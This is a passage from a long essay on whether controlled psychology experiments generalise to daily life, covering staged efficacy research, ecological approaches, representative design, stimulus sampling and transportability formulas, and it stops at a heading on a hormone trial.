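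Defenders of the sequence reply that a programme that fails with motivated participants and expert staff is unlikely to do better without them, so it is reasonable to reject it early. This is plausible for an intensive programme, but less so for something like the brief advice. Its effect on each person is small enough for a modest efficacy trial to miss, but would add up across a large population.

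Another reply is that researchers can fix the controlled stage and still put it first. They could run efficacy trials with a mixture of ordinary staff and specialists, for example, and record how many of the people they approached agreed to take part. Glasgow and colleagues recommend much the same, and they disagreed with a reviewer of their article who had suggested giving up efficacy studies altogether. They want researchers to study moderators, such as the type of clinic or the participants' income, in efficacy trials as well as in later ones, and they want journals to require more information about external validity. Only one of the 22 items in the CONSORT guidelines, which many medical journals use for reports of randomised trials, directly addressed external validity.

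Some recent versions of the sequence also run in both directions. *Development of the Physical Activity Research Opportunities (PARO) framework* keeps efficacy and effectiveness as research phases but treats them as iterative, so findings from ordinary settings can shape the next controlled study.

These replies seem to justify a controlled first stage, but not the habit of choosing whatever has the largest effect under ideal conditions. Glasgow and colleagues overstate their case when they call it "highly unlikely" that programmes that succeed in efficacy studies will do well in effectiveness studies. They mostly infer this from how the two kinds of trial differ. They report few successful effectiveness trials, but this could be because programmes failed in them or because hardly anyone had run them. Green and Glasgow (2006), in *Evaluating the Relevance, Generalization, and Applicability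 of Research*, accept that well-controlled efficacy studies are important for determining causes, but object that the evidence consists almost entirely of such studies.

### The comparison with drug development

Drug development is the usual model for a staged sequence, and its later stages are actually carried out. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur* describes the process. Every year researchers create or screen thousands of new molecules, looking for ones that alter a particular biochemical process. They adjust the promising ones to reduce unwanted interactions, check how the body would absorb and excrete them, and test them on animals. They then give low doses to healthy volunteers before running large clinical trials with patients. More than 99% of the molecules turn out to be useless, for example because other substances in the body cancel their effects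 or because they have unacceptable side effects.

The same article argues that psychological research often "does not make it past the molecule stage", meaning that psychologists rarely find out whether a published effect occurs in daily life or has a practical use. One of its examples is prejudice reduction, which social psychologists have studied for over 70 years. A search for randomised studies on the subject that measured consequential outcomes at least a month later found barely a handful.

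The comparison helps separate the quality of the first stage from the value of the whole sequence. An early result about a molecule is a very poor guide to whether it will become a medicine, but this does little harm because nobody prescribes a drug based on a laboratory test, and regulators do not allow it. A company in the United States must show through controlled clinical trials that a new drug is effective before selling it, so it has to pay for the later stages to earn anything from the earlier ones.

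Psychologists face no such requirement. They can publish a controlled finding, teach it and write popular books about it before anyone has tested it elsewhere. *An introduction to implementation science for the non-specialist* describes similar incentives in academic medicine, where careers have depended on studying highly selected patients and publishing in good journals, and researchers typically did not concern themselves with whether their findings improved public health. Courts may put some pressure on jury researchers by ignoring unrealistic studies, but researchers who don't need to persuade a court can disregard that pressure.

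The analogy is imperfect in other ways. Glasgow and colleagues point out that a pill is presumed to be the same whoever hands it over, while the effect of counselling depends on the counsellor, the client and how they get on. They also note that drug companies spend far more than behavioural researchers on showing, before any trial, that a treatment changes the process it is supposed to change. Both differences suggest that a behavioural finding needs the later stages more than a drug does. But the 99% figure is a poor guide to how many psychological effects would fail, because companies screen molecules in bulk and psychologists usually start from a theory or an observation.

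Even regulators don't require drugs to be tested under fully realistic conditions. The trials that companies run to get drugs approved usually take selected patients and follow a strict protocol, so they are closer to efficacy trials than to tests in ordinary use. Drug regulation shows that an outside body can make researchers carry out later stages of testing, but it doesn't guarantee the last step from a controlled trial to everyday practice.

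Health researchers adopted the sequence used for drug trials, but without an equivalent of the drug regulator. Glasgow and colleagues say that Flay, Greenwald and Cullen all assumed successful efficacy trials would lead naturally to effectiveness trials, but that this did not happen. Glasgow and Chambers (2012), in *Developing Robust, Sustainable, Implementation Systems*, describe researchers as still following a linear pipeline modelled on drug research, with only occasional effectiveness trials.

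### A hundred candidate effects

An invented example shows how much depends on the later studies. Psychologists test 100 possible effects, each in a controlled study, and 40 pass. Ten of those 40 would hold in daily life, but nobody can tell which ten without realistic studies. A realistic study costs ten times as much as a controlled one and, in this simplified example, always gives the right answer.

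| | All 40 followed up | 4 of the 40 followed up, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Effects known to hold | 10 | 1 on average |
| Effects known not to hold | 30 | 3 on average |
| Effects that passed but remain unchecked | 0 | 36, of which about 9 would hold |
| Total cost, in controlled studies | 500 | 140 |
| Cost per effect known to hold | 50 | about 140 |

If the psychologists check all 40 effects in real conditions, they can confidently recommend the ten that hold there and warn people about the other 30. If they check only four, the journals still contain 40 effects supported by sound experiments, and a teacher or manager who picks one of the 36 unchecked effects has about a 1 in 4 chance that it will hold in real conditions.

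Four checks are also too few to reveal how reliable the other effects are. If the true success rate is a quarter, there is about a 30% chance that none of the four effects holds, which could lead people to dismiss the whole field, and about a 26% chance that two or more hold, which would suggest a success rate of at least half. The psychologists may also choose the effects they are most confident about instead of choosing at random. Three of the four might then hold, and the field would look far more reliable than it is.

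If the psychologists follow up only four of the 40 effects that passed the controlled studies, control first can be the worse use of the money. Suppose that none of the 60 rejected effects would have held in daily life, which is the most favourable assumption for the staged approach. The 100 controlled studies and four realistic ones cost 140 units and find one effect that holds, on average. The same money would pay for 14 realistic studies on candidates picked at random, which would find 1.4 on average. With full follow-up, the staged approach costs 500 units and finds ten effects, while 50 realistic studies on random candidates would cost the same and find five on average. At these prices, the staged approach finds more effects for the same money once the psychologists follow up at least seven of the 40.

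A defender could answer that psychologists who can afford only four realistic studies should run ten controlled ones rather than 100, since about four of the ten would pass. The whole programme would then cost 50 units and find one effect that holds. This is right, so a small budget for realistic studies is no objection to control first. The waste comes from producing controlled findings much faster than anyone checks them. Some of the unchecked experiments may still be useful as tests of a theory, as Mook argues, but that is no reason to expect the effects in daily life.

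The case for control first therefore depends on its last premise. The other three premises, with their qualifications, support starting with controlled studies only if realistic studies follow. Whether they do depends on what researchers choose to do and what their funders and journals reward.

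## The case for realism from the start

Some psychologists want researchers to study behaviour in its usual surroundings first and take it into the laboratory afterwards. They think controlled studies often isolate the wrong thing, because the mind adjusts to each situation and a task without its usual context may produce a process that exists only in that task. Following up such a finding in real conditions would not help, since the process would not occur there.

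### Neisser's complaint about memory research

Ulric Neisser, whose 1967 book *Cognitive Psychology* brought the field together, soon became one of its critics. In a 1976 passage that Holleman and colleagues quote, he warned that an experiment may differ from the everyday world in crucial ways, and that its results "may be irrelevant to the phenomena that one would really like to explain". He went further in 1978, in his opening address to a conference on practical aspects of memory.

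Kvavilashvili and Ellis identify three criticisms of laboratory research in the address. The first is that it had established few principles, some of which would be obvious to kindergarten children, such as the finding that people remember stories better than meaningless material. The second is that it had neglected questions of practical importance, such as why people forget appointments. The third is that its word lists had so little in common with what people remember in daily life that the results were unlikely to hold there.

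Only the last charge is about the realism of experiments. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) point out that the dispute was about what memory researchers should study, how, and where. These are separate choices, since a psychologist can study forgotten appointments in a laboratory or have people learn word lists at home. Much of what Neisser wanted was a change of topic, and he largely got it. By 1988 he thought that quite a few people were probably working on any interesting memory phenomenon, and he praised the new laboratory research.

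In 1976 Neisser asked psychologists to study variables that are "ecologically important rather than those that are easily manageable". He had never asked them to close their laboratories, though Banaji and Crowder's reply assumed that he had. His own research on attention followed his advice, using a highly artificial display to study a question that came from ordinary experience. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering the Father of Cognitive Psychology*, he was looking out of a window at twilight when he realised that he could attend either to the world outside or to the reflection of the room. He and Robert Becklen then showed people two films superimposed on one screen. People who were counting the passes in a basketball game failed to notice a woman walking through with an umbrella.

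The history of research on remembering to carry out plans, one of the topics Neisser named, gives some support to both sides. Meier (2019), in *Toward an Ecological Approach to Prospective Memory?*, describes early studies in everyday settings as full of interesting observations but lacking a systematic agenda. Progress came after 1990, when Einstein and McDaniel introduced a laboratory task. Participants worked on a memory test and also had to press a key whenever a particular word appeared, much as a driver heading home has to remember to stop at the supermarket. Researchers used such tasks to find out, for example, which kinds of cue make an intention easier to remember.

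But Meier also cites a study in which people's scores on laboratory tasks did not correlate with their everyday lapses. The laboratory task may therefore measure something other than what Neisser had in mind. The correlation could also be missing because people who know they are forgetful write themselves more reminders.

### The argument that a later check comes too late

Kingstone, Smilek and colleagues (2005), in *Cognitive ethology*, make a more radical case than Neisser did. They want psychologists to study human attention as ethologists study animal behavior, in natural surroundings. They object to two assumptions behind laboratory research. One is that mental processes are stable across situations, which lets researchers make claims about daily life without leaving the laboratory. The other is that researchers learn most about a process by holding everything constant except the factor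 they manipulate, which makes the laboratory less and less like daily life.

Kingstone and colleagues give two reasons why a later check in real conditions may not fix the problems that experimental control creates. First, researchers often come to define a process by the controls they used to study it, so it is unclear what would count as the same process elsewhere. Second, if they do find something similar in a real setting, anyone can attribute it to one of the many factors they did not control. Kingstone and colleagues add that attention is a complex system, and some of its properties emerge only when several variables change together, so an experiment that changes one variable at a time will not reveal them.

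Their main example is a task devised by Michael Posner. Participants look at a dot between two boxes on a screen and press a key when a target appears in either box. They respond faster if a flash or an arrow has just directed them to the correct box. A flash has this effect even if it doesn't predict where the target will appear, so researchers called the response reflexive. They thought people followed an arrow only by choice, when it usually pointed to the correct box.

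In 1998 Friesen and Kingstone replaced the arrow with a simple drawing of a face whose eyes looked left or right. The direction of the eyes didn't predict where the target would appear, but participants still responded faster to targets on the side the eyes were looking at. Friesen, Kingstone and another colleague then got the same result with arrows that didn't predict the target's location. Researchers had been wrong about arrows for more than 20 years, and Kingstone and colleagues blame the assumption of stability, which they say discouraged researchers from comparing the task with real life.

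The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kingstone and colleagues draw. Looking at everyday scenes did suggest that eyes might matter, but the researchers corrected the mistake with the same artificial task. Kingstone and colleagues also mention that the 1981 experiment behind the mistake tested fewer than ten people and flashed the arrow for only 25 milliseconds. A larger laboratory study might have found the error without anyone looking at everyday scenes.

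Cognitive ethologists reverse the usual sequence by first observing behaviour in its natural setting, which gives them their hypotheses, and then running experiments to explain what they saw. Mind Hacks' *through a lab darkly* (2008) quotes their favourite example, a 1994 study in which Land and Lee recorded where drivers looked on a winding road. Drivers looked towards a point on the inside of each bend one or two seconds before reaching it. Other researchers then used a driving simulator to vary how much of this point drivers could see. The simulator gave them control, but they needed the road study to know what to vary. Ma, Dawson and colleagues (2022), in *Embodying cognitive ethology*, note that the approach keeps most of cognitive psychology's traditional assumptions about how thinking works.

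### The woman in the waiting room

People shown photographs and films tend to look at faces, especially the eyes. In *Potential social interactions are important to social attention*, Laidlaw, Foulsham, Kingstone and colleagues (2011) tested whether people do the same when the other person is in the room and could look back.

*Out of the lab and into the waiting room* (Jarrett, 2011) describes how the researchers fitted 26 students with mobile eye trackers, supposedly for a task that involved finding their way from room to room. An experimenter then left to fetch an instruction sheet, and for two minutes the tracker recorded where each student looked. Half of the students shared the room with a 24-year-old woman who was working for the researchers. She quietly filled in a questionnaire and looked directly at the student three times with a neutral expression. The other students saw a monitor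 playing a film of her behaving the same way.

Students in the second group looked at the filmed woman far more than at a blank computer monitor elsewhere in the room, while students who shared the room with her looked at her no more than at the monitor. Pasqualette and Kulke (2023), in *Effects of emotional content on social inhibition of gaze*, read the average looking times off the original graph as about 15 seconds for the film and less than one second for the woman herself. Students who rated their own social skills lower tended to look more at the woman in the room, but social skills made no difference to how much students looked at the film.

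Pasqualette and Kulke ran a similar experiment with 48 people in Germany, after a journal had accepted their plan. They adjusted the screen so that the woman looked about the same size in both conditions, in case people had to look more directly at a smaller image. Participants again looked at the woman more often and for longer when she was on the screen. Whether she was smiling, frowning or neutral made no reliable difference.

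The usual explanation is that looking both gathers information and signals interest to other people. A person on a screen cannot receive that signal, so the viewer can stare freely. In a waiting room, staring at a stranger may seem rude or start an awkward conversation.

This is good evidence that screen studies can miss something basic about how people look at each other, but weaker evidence that no later study can rescue a laboratory finding. Laidlaw and colleagues' randomised experiment varied whether the other person was present, much as Wilson and Donnerstein varied whether jurors believed their verdict mattered. It identified presence as a moderator and showed where the earlier finding held. Laidlaw and colleagues say that people do have a bias towards looking at others, because the students who saw the film clearly showed it.

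### Which real world?

Wu, Bischof and Kingstone (2013), in *Looking while eating*, found that the waiting room doesn't represent all of real life either, because people don't avoid looking at one another when they share a meal. They gave students a small salad to eat, either alone or with a stranger, and filmed them with hidden cameras. The students thought the study was about taste. Those who ate in pairs looked up from their food more often than those who ate alone. Wu and colleagues also compared how often people looked at each other during the meal with how often the students in the waiting room had looked at the woman with them.

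| Situation | Looks at the other person per minute |
|---|---|
| Waiting room, with a silent stranger | 0.9 |
| Meal, pairs who did not talk throughout | 2.9 |
| Meal, pairs who talked throughout | 9.6 |

The comparison is rough because the figures come from two separate experiments, with 13 people in the waiting room and 18 pairs at the meal, and even the quieter pairs talked a little. But the differences are large, and they make sense if people follow the manners of the situation, since it is polite to ignore a stranger in a waiting room but rude to stare at your food for a whole meal with someone.

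Studies in other settings have found different results. Ma and colleagues describe a study in which people wore an eye tracker while walking across a campus to buy coffee, then watched clips of the walk in a laboratory a week later. They looked at similar things overall, but were more likely to look at pedestrians who came close when they were in the laboratory. *Reduced Gaze Following and Attention to Heads* cites several studies in which people attracted as much attention in live interactions as on a screen.

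Holleman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to name the particular context that interests them instead of asking whether an experiment generalises to "the real world". In gaze research, that might be strangers waiting together, strangers eating together or an employer interviewing an applicant. Their advice also counts against Kingstone and colleagues' broadest claims. If attention changes with every situation, a finding from a waiting room is no more reliable a guide to behaviour at a dinner than a laboratory finding. But people do spend time in waiting rooms, so a result that holds only there still describes behaviour in an everyday situation.

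### Representative design as a procedure

Brunswik had proposed a way of choosing contexts long before this dispute. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2024), in *Representative design*, recommend reviving it. In outline, a researcher would:

1. Name the environment that the conclusion is meant to cover.
2. Sample situations from it, or construct situations that match it, and leave in place the features that normally occur together.
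3. Have each participant respond to many of these situations.
4. Separate the influences of the different features afterwards, in the analysis.

A jury researcher might draw 60 cases at random from the court records of all robbery trials in one state over five years, and have each mock juror read 20 of them. Confident witnesses would then appear alongside strong physical evidence as often as they do in those courts. The researcher would use the variation between cases to estimate how much the witnesses' confidence affected the verdicts.

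Brunswik thought that ordinary experiments distort the environment by tying variables together or untying them. For example, if an experimenter makes the credible witness a doctor and the discredited one a thief, credibility becomes tied to social standing, and nobody can tell which affected the verdict. If the experimenter gives every witness the same job, the two are untied, but jurors may then behave differently than they would in a court, where the two usually go together.

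Brunswik used the method in a study of size perception that he published in 1944. An experimenter accompanied a student during her daily activities, stopped her at intervals, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The experimenter then measured the object. Her estimates followed the real sizes very closely, even though a distant object casts a much smaller image on the eye than the same object nearby. The study had one participant and a large sample of situations, the opposite of most experiments.

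Holleman, Dhami and colleagues cite overconfidence as a case in which representative design cast doubt on an established finding. In many experiments, people were more confident in their answers to general-knowledge questions than their accuracy justified. But the experimenters had often chosen questions with surprising answers, such as whether Rome or New York is further north. Most people judge by climate and wrongly choose New York. Climate is usually a good guide to latitude, so relying on it is reasonable. When researchers sampled questions at random from a defined set, such as all pairs of large cities, much of the overconfidence disappeared.

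The method requires a list of situations to sample from, and for most of life nobody has made one. Court records list trials, but there is no register of conversations or family quarrels. Reconstructing 60 trials also takes far more work than writing a single summary. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues reply that virtual reality can make such studies easier, and that researchers do not need a large pool of participants because each one responds to many situations. A small pool is enough for learning how a few people respond, but it would be a poor basis for claims about people in general.

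Leaving causes mixed together also makes their effects harder to separate. If two features have a correlation of *r* across the sampled situations, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if the features were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.9 the factor is about 5.3, so the researcher needs roughly five times as many situations for the same precision. Sampling more situations will not separate a feature's effect from that of a cause the researcher did not measure. This is the strongest reason for preferring experiments, and Holleman, Dhami and colleagues partly accept it. They want psychologists to keep using ordinary experiments, but within representative design, by first learning how people are adapted to an environment and then altering parts of it.

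### Why the number of materials matters

The case for sampling materials does not depend on any theory about how the mind adapts. It follows from ordinary statistics, and Song and Schwarz's study of invented food additives illustrates it well. Write participant *i*'s rating of how harmful name *j* sounds as

*yᵢⱼ* = *a* + (*β* + *bᵢ*)*xⱼ* + *pᵢ* + *sⱼ* + *eᵢⱼ*

where *x* is 1 for a name that is hard to pronounce and 0 for an easy one. *β* is the average effect of hard pronunciation, *b* is how far one participant's own effect departs from that average, and *p* is a participant's general tendency to give high ratings. *s* is how harmful a name sounds for any other reason, such as a resemblance to the name of a poison, and *e* is leftover noise.

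Suppose that *n* participants each rate *m* names, half of them hard and half easy. A researcher estimates *β* by subtracting the average rating of the easy names from that of the hard ones. The error variance of this estimate is

*B*/*n* + 4*S*/*m* + 4*E*/(*nm*)

where *B*, *S* and *E* are the variances of *b*, *s* and *e*. The term *p* drops out because everyone rates both kinds of name. More participants reduce the part that contains *B*, but only more names can reduce the part that contains *S*. If all three variances are 1, the typical error of the estimate, in points on the rating scale, is:

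| | 10 names | 50 names |
|---|---|---|
| 20 participants | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 2,000 participants | 0.63 | 0.28 |

With ten names, recruiting 100 times as many participants hardly helps. Adding 40 names to the small study does much more.

A common analysis averages each participant's ratings of the hard names and of the easy ones, then tests the difference across participants. This leaves out *S*. In the example, even if hard pronunciation had no effect, a researcher with 20 participants and ten names would find a statistically significant difference about four times in ten. With 2,000 participants, they would find one more than nine times in ten, because the test would detect almost any accidental difference between the two sets of names.

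Song and Schwarz used a pilot study to select their ten names from 16. They got the same result in a second experiment, but with the same names, so any accidental difference between the hard and easy ones would have appeared again. Bahník and Vranka's successful repetition has the same limitation. Bahník and Vranka's failure to find the effect with 50 new names is more informative, because such accidents matter much less in a larger set. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur* also describes an experiment by Song and Schwarz in which participants expected amusement park rides with hard names to be more adventurous. This is some evidence that the effect extends beyond food additives, but the experiment compared only three hard names with three easy ones.

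Neither pair of researchers sampled names from real food labels, so even the larger study does not show how pronunciation affects shoppers. But it makes the original explanation much less likely to be right for names in general.

Tal Yarkoni extended this criticism to much of psychology in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022). Psychologists state broad conclusions, for example that things seem riskier when they are hard to process. But their statistical models usually treat only the participants as a sample from a larger population, so strictly speaking the results apply only to the particular names, instructions and laboratories in the study.

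One of Yarkoni's examples is verbal overshadowing, the finding that people become worse at recognising a face after describing it in words. Dozens of laboratories tested this together, all using the same film of a robbery. The combined result was a very precise estimate of the effect for that film, but it gave little evidence about other faces because there was only one film (*m* = 1). A mock-jury experiment based on a single murder case has the same weakness, however many jurors take part.

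Yarkoni recommends that researchers vary their materials, include that variation in their statistical models and make narrower claims. An experiment with one film cannot show how much the effect varies from one film to another. It may vary little, as a defender of the original studies could argue, in which case a single film would be enough. The benefit of spacing out practice is better established because researchers have found it with many kinds of material.

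### Mapping the possible experiments

Almaatouq and colleagues proposed another solution in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature* (2022). They complain that psychologists run experiments one at a time, each with its own task and population, so nobody can combine the results. In their integrative design, researchers list the ways experiments on a topic could differ and treat each combination as a point in a "design space". They then run many experiments from across this space and look for theories that predict the results of experiments they have not yet run.

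Holleman, Dhami and colleagues object that many points in such a space will be situations that people rarely meet or that could not exist. One study that Almaatouq and colleagues praise sampled possible gambles far more densely than earlier research, but nobody knows how closely those gambles resemble the choices people make in life. Researchers also have to decide which dimensions to include, and the number of possible experiments quickly becomes unmanageable.

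A formula helps to show what each side can offer. Let *E*(*z*) now stand for the size of an effect in situation *z*, and *w*(*z*) for the share of the target environment made up of such situations. The average effect in that environment is

Σ *w*(*z*) *E*(*z*)

where the sum runs over all the situations. Representative design estimates this average directly, because sampling from the environment gives each situation its proper weight. Integrative design estimates *E*(*z*) across many situations but provides no weights. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues are right that the average is unknown without them.

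But integrative design has an advantage if the environment changes. Suppose courts begin to hold many trials by video. A researcher who had sampled only traditional trials would have to start again, while one who had already tested both kinds could keep the estimates and update the weights. Someone would still have to survey courts to find out how common each kind of trial is, and Holleman, Dhami and colleagues note that social scientists rarely do this kind of survey.

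### Experiments on bias and disparities between groups

The missing weights matter most when people use experiments to explain large social problems. Joseph Cesario argued in *What can experimental studies of bias tell us about real-world group disparities?* (2022) that experiments on racial and other biases cannot explain such problems. To study racial disparities in police shootings, for example, researchers show students photographs of Black and white men holding either guns or harmless objects, and the students must quickly press "shoot" or "don't shoot." In many of these experiments, they mistakenly shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men.

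The photographs differ only in the man's race and what he is holding. Cesario objects that this design removes information police officers normally use, such as what the dispatcher told them and how the person has been behaving. With that information, race might have much less influence on the decision. The experiments also leave out other possible causes of the disparity, including differences in how often each group encounters the police in dangerous situations. Researchers have not systematically tested whether the conditions that produce the laboratory effect are present when officers decide whether to shoot. Cesario concluded that psychologists should abandon this kind of research.

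In terms of the formula, the experiments estimate *E*(*z*) for a situation that may rarely occur. This is a strong objection to using them to explain how much of a disparity is due to biased decisions. It does not affect the narrower conclusion that race alone can change a quick judgment, which is the kind of claim Mook defended.

The journal published 29 commentaries on the article. The strongest objection appears in the title of one of them, *Missing context from experimental studies amplifies, rather than negates, racial bias in the real world*. Cesario's argument is most damaging if the missing information would reduce bias, but that information could also increase bias. Suppose officers have stopped Black residents more often than white residents for the same behaviour. Black residents will then be more likely to have a police record, and an officer who considers the record will treat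 two people who behaved alike differently. An experiment that leaves out the record would underestimate the bias.

So the experiments cannot show whether they overstate or understate bias, which is a problem for both sides. Starting with real shootings would not remove this uncertainty. Police reports include much of the missing context, but they cover only people the police encountered, and in them race is hard to separate from neighbourhood, income and previous contact with officers. Researchers could instead run the experiment with police officers, adding the missing information one piece at a time, and see whether the effect of race grows or shrinks. They would still need records from real encounters to learn how often officers have each piece of information when they decide whether to shoot.

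## What counts as checking a controlled finding

All sides agree that psychologists need evidence from outside the laboratory before they make claims about daily life. But people count very different things as a check, from noticing that an experiment looks lifelike to running a randomised trial where the behaviour normally occurs. To judge how good a check is, it helps to know what a researcher must establish before expecting a result to hold elsewhere.

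### Three conditions for carrying a result elsewhere

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie set out three conditions in their book *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). Diener, Northcott and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Experiments*, summarise them. Anyone who expects an experimental result to hold in a new setting needs good reason to believe that:

1. the cause produced the effect in the experiment;
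2. the same cause can produce the effect in the new setting;
3. the new setting has the support factors, meaning the other things the cause needs in order to work.

Hardie (2012) gives the example of security cameras, which need enough police nearby to make an arrest likely. A randomised trial might show that cameras reduced crime in the streets where researchers installed them. Doubling the number of streets would make that conclusion more certain, but would not reveal how many police another town has. Diener and colleagues write that an experiment's rigour bears only on the first condition, and that the other two require knowledge of the new setting.

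Realistic studies have the same limitation. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, describes a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers about nutrition and supplied extra food for their children. It covered rural districts with about 9 million people, and malnutrition fell. World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall. Bangladesh then set up a similar programme. According to a Save the Children assessment, after six years malnutrition was as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it, even though caregivers in the programme areas knew more about feeding children.

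The programme failed partly because families often gave the child the programme's food instead of the usual meal, and gave that meal to someone else. Mothers also often did not decide what their children ate. Men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and mothers-in-law ran the women's work in a sizeable minority of households. Another trial in India would not have revealed this. Howard White, who analysed the failure, reported that he found the explanation about mothers-in-law by reading anthropology.

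Test conditions also help explain why a finding of no effect may not hold elsewhere. In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*, Yeh and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 23 people to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack from aircraft standing on the ground. The average jump was from 0.6 metres, and nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury. The researchers had also approached passengers on ordinary flights, at an average height of 9,146 metres, but those passengers did not take part.

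The parachute trial was satirical, but it made a serious point. If people already believe that a treatment works, those who agree to be randomly assigned may be the ones with least to gain from it. The comparison was fair, and a parachute doesn't help someone who steps out of a parked plane. But the trial lacked height, a support factor that is present whenever anyone needs a parachute. A psychologist who finds no effect in a laboratory may likewise have removed something the cause needs in order to work.

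### Four kinds of check

Researchers can check a controlled finding in four main ways. The table lists them from weakest to strongest evidence about an effect in daily life, using the example of mock jurors who read about a discredited eyewitness.

| Check | What a jury researcher could do | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Judging resemblance | Compare the written summary with a real trial, feature by feature | Whether any of the differences changes the effect |
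| Using more realistic materials | Repeat the experiment with a filmed trial and deliberation | Whether the features still missing change the effect |
| Predicting real outcomes | Test whether people's verdicts in the experiment predict their votes on real juries | Whether discrediting a witness changes verdicts in court |
| Estimating the effect in the field | Randomly vary the treatment of witnesses in real trials, if a court allowed it | Whether the effect is the same in other courts |

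Judging how closely a study resembles real conditions requires no new data. This works well when researchers understand the mechanism, as with the parachute study, whose flaw is clear without a second trial. When they don't understand it, they can list differences but cannot tell which ones matter. Cartwright criticises the US Department of Education for advising schools to look for successful trials in "school settings similar to yours" without specifying which similarities count. Cartwright notes that even three toasters on sale in Oxford probably work differently inside, although all three are designed for the same job.

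Repeating a study with more realistic materials tests whether a particular difference matters. If jurors respond to a discredited witness the same way on film as on paper, the written format probably did not cause the original result. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, point out that such null results are useful because they leave researchers with fewer differences to worry about. But a more realistic film would not have revealed what Wilson and Donnerstein found by changing what jurors believed about the consequences. If a researcher adds film, deliberation and older jurors at once and the effect disappears, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

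To check a finding by prediction, researchers test whether people's scores on a laboratory task predict what they do elsewhere. The economist Dean Karlan did this in *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions* (2005). Members of a small-loan programme in Peru played a trust game, in which one player could pass money to another. The experimenter added to whatever the first player passed, and the second player chose how much to return. A year later, Karlan looked up the players' loan records.

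As predicted, second players who returned more money were more likely to have repaid their loans, so the game seems to have measured a kind of trustworthiness that also matters for real debts. Economists often treat the amount the first player passes as a measure of trust, and expect trust to help people in such programmes save and borrow together. But players who passed more saved less and had more trouble repaying. Karlan suggested that passing money may have measured a willingness to gamble. The loan records therefore revealed a problem with construct validity that would have been hard to see in the game alone.

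A successful prediction still doesn't show that a cause has the same effect in the laboratory and in real conditions. Suppose people who do well on a laboratory test of attention have fewer car accidents. A drug that raises their scores might not make them safer drivers, because the scores may reflect something the drug leaves unchanged, such as general health. Conversely, a drug might help everyone equally in the laboratory and on the road even if the test scores did not predict who had accidents. Meier reported no correlation between laboratory memory tasks and everyday lapses. This is a reason to doubt the tasks as measures of individual people, but it is weaker evidence against the experiments that tested which cues make an intention easier to remember.

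The most direct check is to vary the same cause in the field and estimate its effect there. If the effect appears, the cause works in that setting and its support factors are present, even if the researcher cannot name them. The conclusion still covers only that setting, as the failure in Bangladesh illustrates.

It is also hard to be sure that a laboratory study and a field study have estimated the same effect. Coppock and Green find that such pairs can differ in their subjects, treatments, contexts and outcome measures. In one pair of studies on competition, people solved computer mazes in the laboratory and children ran races in a playground. Another pair, on bribery, used the same treatments, but the subjects were Canadian university students in one study and temporary workers in Burkina Faso in the other. Coppock and Green found no researchers who had systematically changed only the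 setting.

Two results can therefore agree by accident. If people in the field respond half as strongly as students but receive a treatment twice as strong, both studies may find an effect of 4 points. A match in average behaviour is even weaker evidence. People might give away the same share of their money in a laboratory game as in a real charity appeal, but a request from a friend could raise donations in only one of them.

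### Predicting an effect from what differs

Researchers sometimes can't run an experiment in the setting of interest but know how people there differ from those in the original study. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when researchers can adjust an experimental result to fit another population, which they call transporting the result. They thought methodologists had written too much about what can go wrong and too little about the assumptions that would make a generalisation correct. They complained that researchers prefer to discuss threats to validity openly while leaving their own assumptions unstated.

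In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment at each age. They want to know its average effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can take the Los Angeles effects and weight them by the ages of New Yorkers:

*Effect in the target* = Σ *E*(*z*) *w*(*z*)

Representative design estimates this average directly by sampling situations. Here *z* is a value of the moderator, such as an age group. The effects *E*(*z*) come from the experiment and the shares *w*(*z*) from data on the target population.

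Suppose a training video adds 10 points to the test scores of attentive viewers and nothing to those of distracted ones. In the laboratory, where viewers cannot switch it off or check their email, 90% are attentive. At home, only 20% are. The average gains are:

- Laboratory: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 points
- Home: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 points

Both figures are correct. The video helps an attentive viewer as much at home as in the laboratory, so a researcher who tested it in people's homes and found a gain of 2 points would be wrong to conclude that the laboratory result had failed to hold up. Someone trying to improve the result at home should work on viewers' attention before rewriting the video.

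The calculation assumes, among other things, that the effect at each value of the moderator is the same in both settings. If attentive viewers at home gain only 6 points, perhaps because they take the test a week later, the average gain is 1.2 points instead of 2.

Second, the researcher needs to measure the moderator itself or something that relates to it in the same way in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles trial recorded language skills instead of age, and that these skills differ between the cities. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but acquire the skills younger, the average effect is the same in both cities and needs no adjustment. If New Yorkers are older, the effect may need adjusting. The data on language skills can look identical in both cases, so the researcher has to know why the cities differ.

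Third, either the treatment must not change the moderator, or the weights must account for the change. Suppose the video is so lively that half the people at home pay attention once it starts. If attention doesn't affect the scores of people who don't see the video, the average gain is 5 points.

Finally, the experiment must include people at every value of the moderator that occurs in the target population. If the laboratory had sent distracted viewers away, it would have had no estimate for 80% of the people at home. Reweighting cannot correct the parachute trial because nobody in it jumped from a height.

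The formula is a more exact version of Cartwright and Hardie's conditions. A good experiment estimates *E*(*z*) in its own setting, but researchers need other evidence to justify using the same estimates elsewhere and to find out how common each value of *z* is there. Diener and colleagues accept Pearl and Bareinboim's mathematics but conclude that it is no short-cut, because it requires extensive knowledge of the target. They are right, but researchers can use the formula to identify what they need to know. In this example, a survey of how many people pay attention at home would be much cheaper than another experiment.

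### The hormone trial

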